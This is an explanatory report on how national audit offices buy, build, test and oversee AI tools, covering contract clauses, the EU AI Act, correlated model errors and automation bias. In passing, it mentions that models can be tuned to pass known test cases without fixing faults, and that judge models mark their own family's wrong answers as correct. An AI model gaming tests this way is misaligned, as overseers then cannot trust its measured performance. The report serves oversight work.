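The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) uses AI only in commercial products. Its transparency statement, last updated in June 2026, lists four: Microsoft Copilot, a search tool for large collections of documents, Adobe Acrobat, and a travel booking service with a chatbot. The office was already using the search tool when its supplier added AI to recognise shapes and words in pictures, and the office cannot switch off Acrobat's automatic form-filling.

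To keep track of such additions, the ANAO examines the changes that suppliers propose before it installs an update. It also keeps an internal register of its AI uses. Auditors who want to use AI in an audit must document this at the planning stage, then test and review the outputs. Audit offices have found several of these precautions missing in ministries. However, the precautions work best for software on the office's own computers, since a supplier can change a hosted model without sending the customer anything to install.

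The ANAO rates Copilot as low risk because it runs within the office's secure Microsoft environment, does not use the office's data to train models, and is subject to logging and formal evaluation. Most of these reasons concern confidentiality and control, which matter to an office that holds other people's sensitive information, but they do not show how often Copilot leaves something out of a summary.

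The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) buys AI tools and builds its own. Its *AI Strategy* (August 2026) says that GAO will manage the security of commercial models partly "through contract terms and vendor assurance". GAO does not propose to rely on vendors' assurances about accuracy. Its rules on content are stricter: staff must review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, base it on sources that others can verify, and disclose that AI produced it.

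GAO also plans to require records for any AI system that informs a published finding, showing where the data came from, how it was processed and which suppliers' systems handled it. A later reviewer could then trace a figure back to its source, even if nobody can explain what happened inside the model. But much of the strategy describes future work. GAO rates its work on data and infrastructure as "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and the framework for these records does not exist yet. GAO plans standard contract language to protect its data, but the strategy does not mention a right to be told when a supplier changes a model.

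Disclosing that AI produced a text does not replace human review of it. The web version of the FRC's AI guidance has a notice that an AI tool converted it from the original PDF and that no human checked the result. That is acceptable for a convenience copy because a careful reader can check the official document. A similar notice on an audit finding would leave parliament with no reason to believe the finding.

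India's CAG is developing its own language model for auditing with the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering schools, according to Bhardwaj in *CAG bets on AI, cyber audits and sovereign LLM*. The office also aims to train about 5,000 officers in data science, AI and cyber security. Murthy describes the approach as building AI specifically for auditing "rather than relying on general AI tools alone", so the office may also keep using commercial products.

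Bulgaria's audit office developed its AI assistant, ODIS, with INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University. ODIS uses BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model that the office did not build. According to the news site Fakti.bg, the assistant collects public information about a purchase, suggests answers to auditors' questions and cites its sources. It can flag a possible breach of procurement law, but only an auditor decides whether there was one. The office has tested ODIS on real work and expects to use it actively from 2027. The office will keep audit documents in an isolated environment without internet access, which protects them from leaks but does not make the assistant's answers more accurate.

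| Audit office | Approach | What the office can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Commercial tools only | Outputs, logs, updates before installation | Training data, internal logic, changes on the supplier's servers |
| United States | Commercial models and some tools of its own | Sources and processing steps, once the planned records exist | The inside of commercial models |
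| India | Own language model planned, alongside other tools | Potentially training data, versions and logs | Whether the model will do the job as well as a commercial one |
| Bulgaria | Assistant on a national model | Each suggestion, against the documents it cites | Breaches that the assistant fails to flag, unless auditors also read files it cleared |

An audit office that builds its own model can choose the training data and keep old versions, so it could rerun a disputed analysis years later. But owning the model does not let the office trace an output to understandable reasons. A national model may also start from a foreign company's open-weight model and inherit its faults. The builder becomes responsible for testing and repairs, and may be reluctant to publish bad results about its own product.

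Buying an AI tool is cheaper than building one, and is probably the only realistic choice for a small office. Filling in forms does not require a national language model. Building makes more sense when the tool selects which transactions to audit, because an office that cannot explain its selection cannot easily show that it treated audited bodies fairly. A simple program with published rules may be enough for this, and would be easier to check than any language model.

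Audit offices, like ministries, can become locked in to their tools. Du says that Britain's National Audit Office has already adjusted its recruitment as productivity has risen, and that trainees have a richer experience. The FRC warns that AI could gradually erode human knowledge and expertise.

### When the auditor and the ministry use the same model

A second check is useful only if it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose the claims sent to the invented benefits agency contain 1,000 errors, such as back pay entered as income, and the agency's AI tool misses 10 per cent of them, or 100. The auditors later run their own tool over the same files, and it also misses 10 per cent. If the two tools fail independently, the auditors' tool misses 10 of the agency's 100, so 1 per cent of all errors go undetected. If both tools miss the same errors, the auditors' tool catches none of the 100,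 and 10 per cent of all errors go undetected.

Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. If each tool misses a share *p* of the errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when they coincide completely. With *p* at 10 per cent, the formula gives these results for 1,000 errors:

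| Correlation | Errors that both tools miss | Agency's missed errors that the auditors' tool finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

If auditors use the same model as the agency, their errors need not be perfectly correlated with the agency's. The auditors may give the model better instructions, including the rule on back pay that the agency's supplier forgot. The FRC suggests that one language model can review another's work, and that even the same model can provide a meaningful review if its instructions have a different aim. Two models from rival companies, however, may both misread a blurred payslip.

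Research on language models suggests that using a model from a different supplier reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On another set, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. After adjusting for other factors, models from the same company agreed more often by only about 2 percentage points on one set and 7 on the other. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

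A brand name can also be a poor guide to whether two models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly all the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The errors also overlap on legal questions, which are closer to an auditor's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the models was correct on 98.4 per cent. Auditors could therefore send every case on which the models disagree to a person, instead of letting the majority decide. The extra work would depend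 on how often the models disagree.

Other results vary widely with the task and the measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of this correlation is hard to avoid, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

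*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found a weaker effect in a larger comparison of 38 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6. The average score for shared wrong answers was around 0.14, where 0 means no more than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. The study also measured how similar the models' writing was by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared between their texts. The score for shared wrong answers was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the most different. An audit office that wants a second opinion could therefore choose a model by measured differences instead of by the company's name.

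None of these experiments used benefit claims or audit files, and none of their figures belongs in the formula above. The 60 per cent is the share of joint failures in which two models gave the same answer, whereas the formula requires the rate at which they fail together. But the 60 per cent matters when auditors look for differences between their tool's answers and the agency's. If both tools get an income wrong, different figures reveal a problem, but if both average in the back pay and get 1,350 euros, the comparison doesn't show the error.

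Auditors who use one model to grade another also risk overrating the model they are testing. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. An audit office that tests an agency's chatbot this way could publish an error rate that is much too low, unless it first checks the judge's marks against known correct answers.

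The simplest protection is a check without a language model. Once someone has confirmed the figures on the payslips, an ordinary program can do the calculation. Auditors can also work through a random sample by hand, as in the earlier example, and count what both tools missed. If they want to use a different model from the agency's, they first have to find out which one the agency uses, and some agencies don't know.

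When an audit office and the agency it audits share an AI supplier, two further problems arise that better instructions cannot solve. If the supplier withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, it may interrupt both the agency's work and the audit. The audit office may also have to judge a ministry's purchase from a company that the office itself relies on. This need not bias the auditors, but publishing a list of the office's AI suppliers, as the ANAO does, at least lets parliament notice the connection.

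### Automation bias and suppliers' claims

Nearly every audit office promises that a human will make the final judgement, but this offers little protection if the human usually accepts the AI's output. NFRA warns that fluent, well-presented output is likely to invite automation bias, leading auditors to challenge it less than they would a colleague's work. In its view, relying on such output indiscriminately may breach an auditor's professional duty of care. NFRA cites no experiments on how often this bias occurs, so its warning rests on professional judgement.

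The bias can also spoil the tests meant to reveal a tool's faults. Suppose auditors check 1,000 claims that their tool has cleared, and 20 are wrong. If the screen shows "no error found" beside each claim and the auditors accept half of the wrong ones, they will count only 10 errors. They will then report that the tool misses half as many errors as it does, and the office will trust it more.

Auditors can largely prevent this by working out their own answer before they see the tool's. The FRC suggests something similar for an AI-generated list of risks, where the reviewer can draw up an independent list and compare the two. This makes the review take longer, so offices that have promised savings will be tempted to skip this step. NFRA tells auditors not to let efficiency gains reduce the time for review and challenge.

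NFRA also says audit firms should not rely on a supplier's claims about accuracy or reliability without evaluating the tool themselves, or accept a "low risk" label without testing the tool from time to time. They should validate a tool before using it in a live audit, and again after a material change such as a new version of the model. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes would have failed this standard on several counts, since the buyer accepted promises about security and bias without test results.

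The guidance appeared while the largest accounting firms were rapidly introducing AI into their audits, according to the Financial Express. It comes from NFRA's staff, adds no binding rules, and applies to private auditors, so India's SAI does not have to follow it. But an SAI could still adopt the advice on suppliers' claims, and would then be better placed to demand that ministries do the same.

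A small audit office could not test every tool thoroughly. NFRA therefore wants the effort to match the risk, so that a translation aid gets less scrutiny than an AI agent that selects and tests samples on its own. SAIs could also divide the testing, because many buy the same products. The CAG of India already proposes to pool AI resources with other SAIs. If these resources included test results, an office with three IT specialists could start from a larger office's findings and test the tools only on its own country's documents, language and laws.

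## Rights of access in contracts, registers and law

Audit offices can share test results, but they cannot test a product that a supplier keeps closed or read logs that nobody kept. An auditor's right of access may come from the public body's contract, the statute governing the audit office, or AI laws that require companies and public bodies to keep records. Such rights can fill gaps in the records, limit a supplier's secrecy and give warning of changes. They don't make it possible to trace a model's output to understandable reasons, and they are of little use to an audit office that has no one to interpret the information it receives.

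### What a contract can require

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are standard terms that a public buyer can attach to its ordinary contract. The Commission calls them a working document, not its official position. Public bodies have no legal duty to use them, according to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

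The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy for federal agencies. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, its director, Vought (2025), told them to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. The memo's aims include avoiding lock-in and tracking performance, according to an OECD summary with the same title (2026). OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) then gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require terms on truthfulness and neutrality in contracts for large language models.

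The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole federal government, has drafted a far more detailed clause. Its proposal, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), was open for comment until 3 August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version. The American column below combines OMB's guidance on documents with the draft clause as *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes it.

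| Subject | EU model clauses | US guidance and draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Design choices, data sources, signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups | Acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards |
| Logs | Supplier keeps the logs it controls and hands them over when the contract ends | Logs track processing without capturing government data |
| Testing | Supplier tests before delivery, on request in the buyer's own environment | Government may run its own automated tests |
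| Updates | New documentation after a "substantial modification" | 30 days' notice of planned material changes |
| Inspection | Buyer may audit once a year or after a substantial modification | Contractor passes the terms down the supply chain or collects written confirmations |

*Documentation* deals with missing records and suppliers that withhold information. Under the EU clauses, it must be good enough for the public body "or a third party" to judge whether the system meets the contract. In the invented case, the auditor could learn from it which general-purpose model the product used and whether the supplier had ever tested the product on payslips with back pay.

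A buyer can sign the EU clauses without settling how accurate the product must be, because the annex for accuracy is blank. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy an empty shell. He expects buyers with little expertise to fill the gap by citing industry standards or letting bidders propose the terms, which makes the buyer a "rule-taker". Ontario's purchase of AI scribes supports his view, since bidders there earned points for describing their own procedures against bias. Sanchez-Graells also notes that the lighter version of the clauses, for AI that is not high-risk, has no default terms on audits.

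The American documents have a narrower purpose. OMB wants them mainly to establish whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, so they would be of little help to an auditor examining payslips. According to ExecutiveGov, the minimum that agencies should request also includes resources for users and a way for them to give feedback. OMB told agencies not to require sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

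Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies should identify which of OMB's terms are a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a known breach. The Department of Energy has gone further and set mandatory documentation standards for all its AI purchases (DOE (2026)). But OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

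*Logs* are most useful if they show what the system received and produced, but under the American draft they would not. The supplier's staff could not see government data, which protects claimants, but the log would show an auditor only that the product had processed three payslips, not what income it had calculated. The agency would have to store the payslips and recommendations itself, which it could do because the draft makes the government the owner of both and requires export in open formats. Such export would also help with an exit plan. The EU clauses make live access to logs optional, and the supplier's duty covers only the logs under its control, which may exclude those of the model maker and the cloud host.

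*Testing* gives an auditor evidence that does not depend on the supplier's own account. The American draft lets the government keep its test cases and methods secret. BSA, a software industry association, wants agencies to use widely available evaluation methods instead. Suppliers have a fair complaint, because they could lose a contract by failing a secret test. But developers who know the test cases can adjust a model to pass them without fixing the fault. An agency could publish its method and pass mark and keep only the cases secret. The draft already requires the government to explain the basis for ending a contract over OMB's principles.

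*Notice of updates* deals with systems that change after testing, and the American draft is much stronger on this than the EU clauses. A supplier would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and report within seven days of finding that a change had made the results less truthful or otherwise worse. Before retiring a model, it would also have to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for a time. The invented agency could then run 300 old claims with known answers through both.

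Under the EU clauses, the supplier must update the technical documentation only for a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects compliance with the contract or a change that alters the system's purpose. The supplier sends the new documents after the change. A supplier could therefore install a new model, conclude that the system still complies, and tell nobody. A buyer can prevent this by adding a duty to announce every change of model in advance.

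The American draft would exempt a language model inside a common commercial product, such as a word processor, and one whose role is "incidental" to the purchase. Many agencies get AI this way.

### Companies further down the chain

Contracts usually bind only the company that signs them. The American draft tries to solve this by setting separate terms for four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) defines these as the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it to a task, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. In the invented case, the model maker and the cloud host would have their own duties for the first time.

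A prime contractor could instead obtain written confirmation that another company meets the requirements. This is a sensible way to save paperwork, but it gives the auditor one more supplier's claim to check.

PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, says the draft would pass down unworkable duties to developers of open-weight models. It has a point, since anyone can download such a model without signing a contract with its developer. Access matters less for these models because the agency and the auditor can run their own copy, but they still can't make the developer reveal what data it used for training.

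### Naming the state's auditor

The EU clauses give the public buyer a right of inspection, which it can use directly or through someone acting on its behalf. The supplier must answer questions, let its staff give interviews and open its premises, and the buyer may publish the conclusions. An SAI auditing a ministry does not act on the ministry's behalf, so it cannot use this right.

In the terminology of *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a buyer's inspection is a second-party audit, in which one side of a contract checks the other. A ministry that chose a poor product may prefer not to examine that choice closely. It may also decline to inspect because it must pay the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit reveals a breach.

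One extra sentence in the contract could give the SAI the same rights directly and require the supplier to secure them from its subcontractors. The contract should also specify who pays for the audit, so that whether it takes place does not depend on the ministry's budget. As with portable data, the buyer should negotiate these terms before signing.

### What the US Comptroller General may examine

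Federal law gives the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, a right to examine contractors' records under most negotiated contracts above a certain value, and to interview current employees about the transactions involved. This right does not depend on an agency thinking to write it into the contract. The law defines records as documents and other data of any type and in any form. A file of model weights is computer data, so the right arguably covers it.

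This argument is doubtful because the same law also requires that the records directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions related to it. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), a dispute over fixed-price contracts for medicines, the Supreme Court allowed access to records of the products' direct costs, but not to records of research, marketing and other general costs that the company had not allocated to the contracts. A company that trains a general-purpose model for all its customers could argue that its training records are like Merck's research records.

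The right therefore clearly covers documents about an AI purchase, such as invoices and the test reports that the supplier prepared for the agency. It probably also covers the logs, settings and written instructions for that agency's version. GAO could reasonably claim access to a model that the government paid a contractor to build, but it would have a weak case for access to the weights of a commercial general-purpose model. A right to examine records also does not obviously include a right to submit test cases.

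Contractors do not have to create records for GAO that they would not otherwise keep, and purchasing rules exempt many subcontractors that supply commercial products. The company that made the model is often such a subcontractor. It is often safest for GAO to go through the agency, because GAO has a separate right to the agency's own records. If the contract requires the supplier to give the agency test results and notices of changes, GAO can get them from the agency's files without arguing about what the supplier's records include.

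The EU treaties allow the European Court of Auditors to carry out audits on the premises of anyone who receives payments from the EU budget. This includes private companies, but the court could not normally audit a national allowance paid from national taxes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that do not depend on a buyer's bargaining power. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. The invented agency would have to follow the supplier's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell claimants that it helps decide their cases. It would also have to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

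Six months is short for an audit. In the invented case, the auditor selected the woman's file a year after the refusal, and by then the agency could have deleted the log unless another law required its retention. Agencies can keep logs longer, and an SAI could recommend a period that covers its normal audit cycle.

Before first using most high-risk systems, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the rules on AI systems. If an auditor later finds that the agency identified back pay as a risk but did nothing about it, the auditor has evidence of poor management without testing the software.

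The agency writes this assessment itself, and no regulator has to approve it before the system is used. An official could copy general phrases from another agency's form. Auditors can check for this by comparing the risks in the assessment with the complaints and appeals the agency later received.

Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and may not use a system that should be registered but isn't. This could help auditors find systems they don't know about, though the Dutch register shows how incomplete such a list can be. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, which may protect investigations but also hides some of the systems that affect people most.

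None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make certain older systems comply. An SAI that examines a benefits agency in early 2027 can recommend a fundamental rights assessment, but it cannot report the lack of one as a breach of the Act.

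The Act also gives powerful rights of access, but mostly to bodies other than SAIs. Market surveillance authorities can obtain documentation, data and, under strict conditions, source code. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents produced under the Act. An SAI does not belong to either group merely because it audits the government, although national law could give it a similar role.

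The same problem arises with general-purpose models. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on their developers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. A market surveillance authority that lacks information about a model can ask the Commission's AI Office for help. The Act gives national auditors no such right. At most, an SAI auditing its country's surveillance authority may see some of the material in that authority's files, subject to confidentiality rules.

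### Outside audits of model makers

Some American measures would have outsiders audit AI developers directly. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of developers from 2028, and California's approach is a registry of auditors. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

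The Illinois law offers a public auditor the clearest advantage because it requires developers to produce a report every year. A registry helps with the smaller task of identifying assessors, and an entry in it is good evidence of competence only if the state checks applicants properly. The accord covers large companies whose models governments use, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so GAO cannot use it to demand the results.

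INTOSAI's principles let a public auditor use such an audit after checking the assessor and the work, but a published summary is rarely enough for that check. The SAI would need to know who chose and paid the assessor, what the assessor could see, which version it tested and what it left out.

Raji and colleagues found that payment arrangements for audits differ widely in other sectors, from public inspections of nursing homes to private safety tests of children's toys. They warn that a company that controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work, and cite the conflicting reports of an audit at the hiring-software company HireVue. An audit can still have value if the developer pays for it, and accounting firms also take fees from the companies they audit. But an SAI should give the result less weight if the developer could also dismiss the assessor or edit the report.

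A competent, independent assessor can still fail to test for an important problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial-recognition products, but Raji and colleagues say it did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. Its tests then showed that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. An SAI that relied on the earlier results to judge an identity check would have had good evidence about average accuracy but none about accuracy for these groups.

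The same limit applies to audits of model makers. The hypothetical agency's auditor could reasonably rely on a finding that a developer restricts who can change its model, but would still have to test the agency's own product. An annual audit report may also describe a model the agency no longer uses.

### A dossier for each system

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a way to bring these scattered records together. Under American administrative law, courts review an agency's decision on the basis of its written record. Caputo wants that record to include a "Model and System Dossier" when an agency uses AI to help make a rule or decide individual cases.

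The agency would compile the dossier, and a court could consider gaps in it when someone challenges a decision. It would cover:

- the system's purpose, and how much discretion officials have and actually use;
- the sources and known gaps of its data;
- its measured performance, including for different groups;
- attempts to make it fail, and how the agency dealt with the weaknesses found;
- plans for monitoring it;
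- what the agency can reconstruct about individual decisions;
- a log of changes;
- the officials responsible for it;
- contract terms on audits, data and trade secrets.

An auditor of the hypothetical agency could first check the change log to see whether the wrongful refusals began with a new version. The dossier would not explain what happened inside the model, and Caputo does not require it to. If a supplier withheld something, the agency would have to state what was missing and why. Careless agencies could write "trade secret" in every difficult field, so the proposal works only if courts or auditors challenge such entries.

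Caputo also wants agencies to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact when a change significantly affects outcomes, the factors behind them, particular groups of people or the system's basic design. The new version of the identity check in the earlier example would probably meet this test for a material change, because it made more mistakes with a minority despite making fewer overall.

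Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had someone independent verify this. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The presumption would give agencies a reason to keep records before anyone sues them. It would also make superficial audits more harmful, because a badly tested system with an impressive dossier would become harder to challenge.

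Caputo proposes three kinds of auditor. Audit units inside agencies would know the systems best, but he accepts that they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the people they check. GAO and the inspectors general, who investigate individual agencies, would provide outside scrutiny but would need more technical staff to do it. A central office would concentrate on systems that affect many people or decide important matters such as benefits. He suggests OMB as a possible location for this office.

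A central office could share lessons between agencies and stop a weak system before launch. But if it were part of OMB, it would answer to the president, so it could not replace an independent auditor. Agencies might treat a favourable GAO report as protection in court, although INTOSAI's principles leave full responsibility with the government. GAO could reduce this risk by reviewing how well the agencies' own audit units work and testing a selection of systems itself.

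The proposal would also leave out some important uses. Software that only selects families for a fraud investigation may not be part of a formal decision, although an investigation can do a family great harm. A legislature that adopted the proposal could extend the dossier to such software.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Suppliers' objections are strongest when an auditor wants a copy of the model, and the American draft clause largely accommodates them. A contractor would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. According to Crowell & Moring, this protection appeared only after companies had criticised an earlier version. For a benefits audit, lack of access to the source code and weights matters little, because the auditor can check decisions without them.

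"Trade secrets" is a much wider term. A supplier might use it to withhold test results, descriptions of the training data or the written instructions to the model. In the invented case, those instructions put the benefits law into practice. If they omit the rule on back pay, claimants lose money because of a text nobody outside the company may read. The supplier has a weak case for keeping that text from the state's auditor. A contract clause also should not override GAO's statutory rights, though a supplier may well try to rely on it.

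Auditors can meet most of the secrecy objection by inspecting material confidentially. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that all of them had some means of access to confidential information. Caputo similarly suggests that, in lawsuits, a supplier submit secret material to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts, but not to the public. An SAI could ask the supplier to list each item it considers secret, read those items on the supplier's premises, and publish its conclusion without the details.

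Parliament then has to trust a finding whose evidence it cannot see. The SAI can reduce this problem by having a second team review the evidence and by publishing whatever does not reveal the secret, such as error rates. If the supplier refuses inspection, the auditor can report which claims nobody could verify. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights. This rule is sound for benefits and policing but excessive for a tool that books official travel.

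The security objection is also mainly about copies of the model. If every national audit office kept the weights of a valuable model, a thief would have many more places to try, some poorly protected. Auditors can avoid this by running their tests on the supplier's machines, one of the secure access arrangements described earlier. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold an old test report, unless the report describes a weakness the supplier has not yet fixed.

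Cost is a stronger objection, and PSC has asked for phased deadlines and lighter duties. If a yearly inspection cost a supplier 50,000 euros in staff time, that would be 2.5 per cent of the invented agency's contract of 2 million euros a year, but it would exceed the full price of a 40,000-euro contract. Applying the same rule to both contracts would drive small companies away and could leave the government more dependent on large ones.

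Rules scaled to risk reduce the burden on auditors too. According to Caputo, federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If a thorough review took 400 hours, reviewing every use would occupy about 900 people for a year. Thorough reviews of the high-impact uses and 20-hour checks of the rest would need about 150 people. Reviewing two material changes a year to each high-impact system, at 100 hours per change, would need another 56.

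These hours are invented, but Caputo accepts that his proposal depends on figures of this kind. He expects auditors to reuse and automate their tests, so that the work of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Otherwise, he writes, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork and the proposal will have failed. Scaling the rules also strengthens the incentive to understate a system's risk, an incentive the Dutch auditors warned about. In this example, an agency that wrongly labels its benefits tool as low-impact avoids 380 hours of scrutiny.
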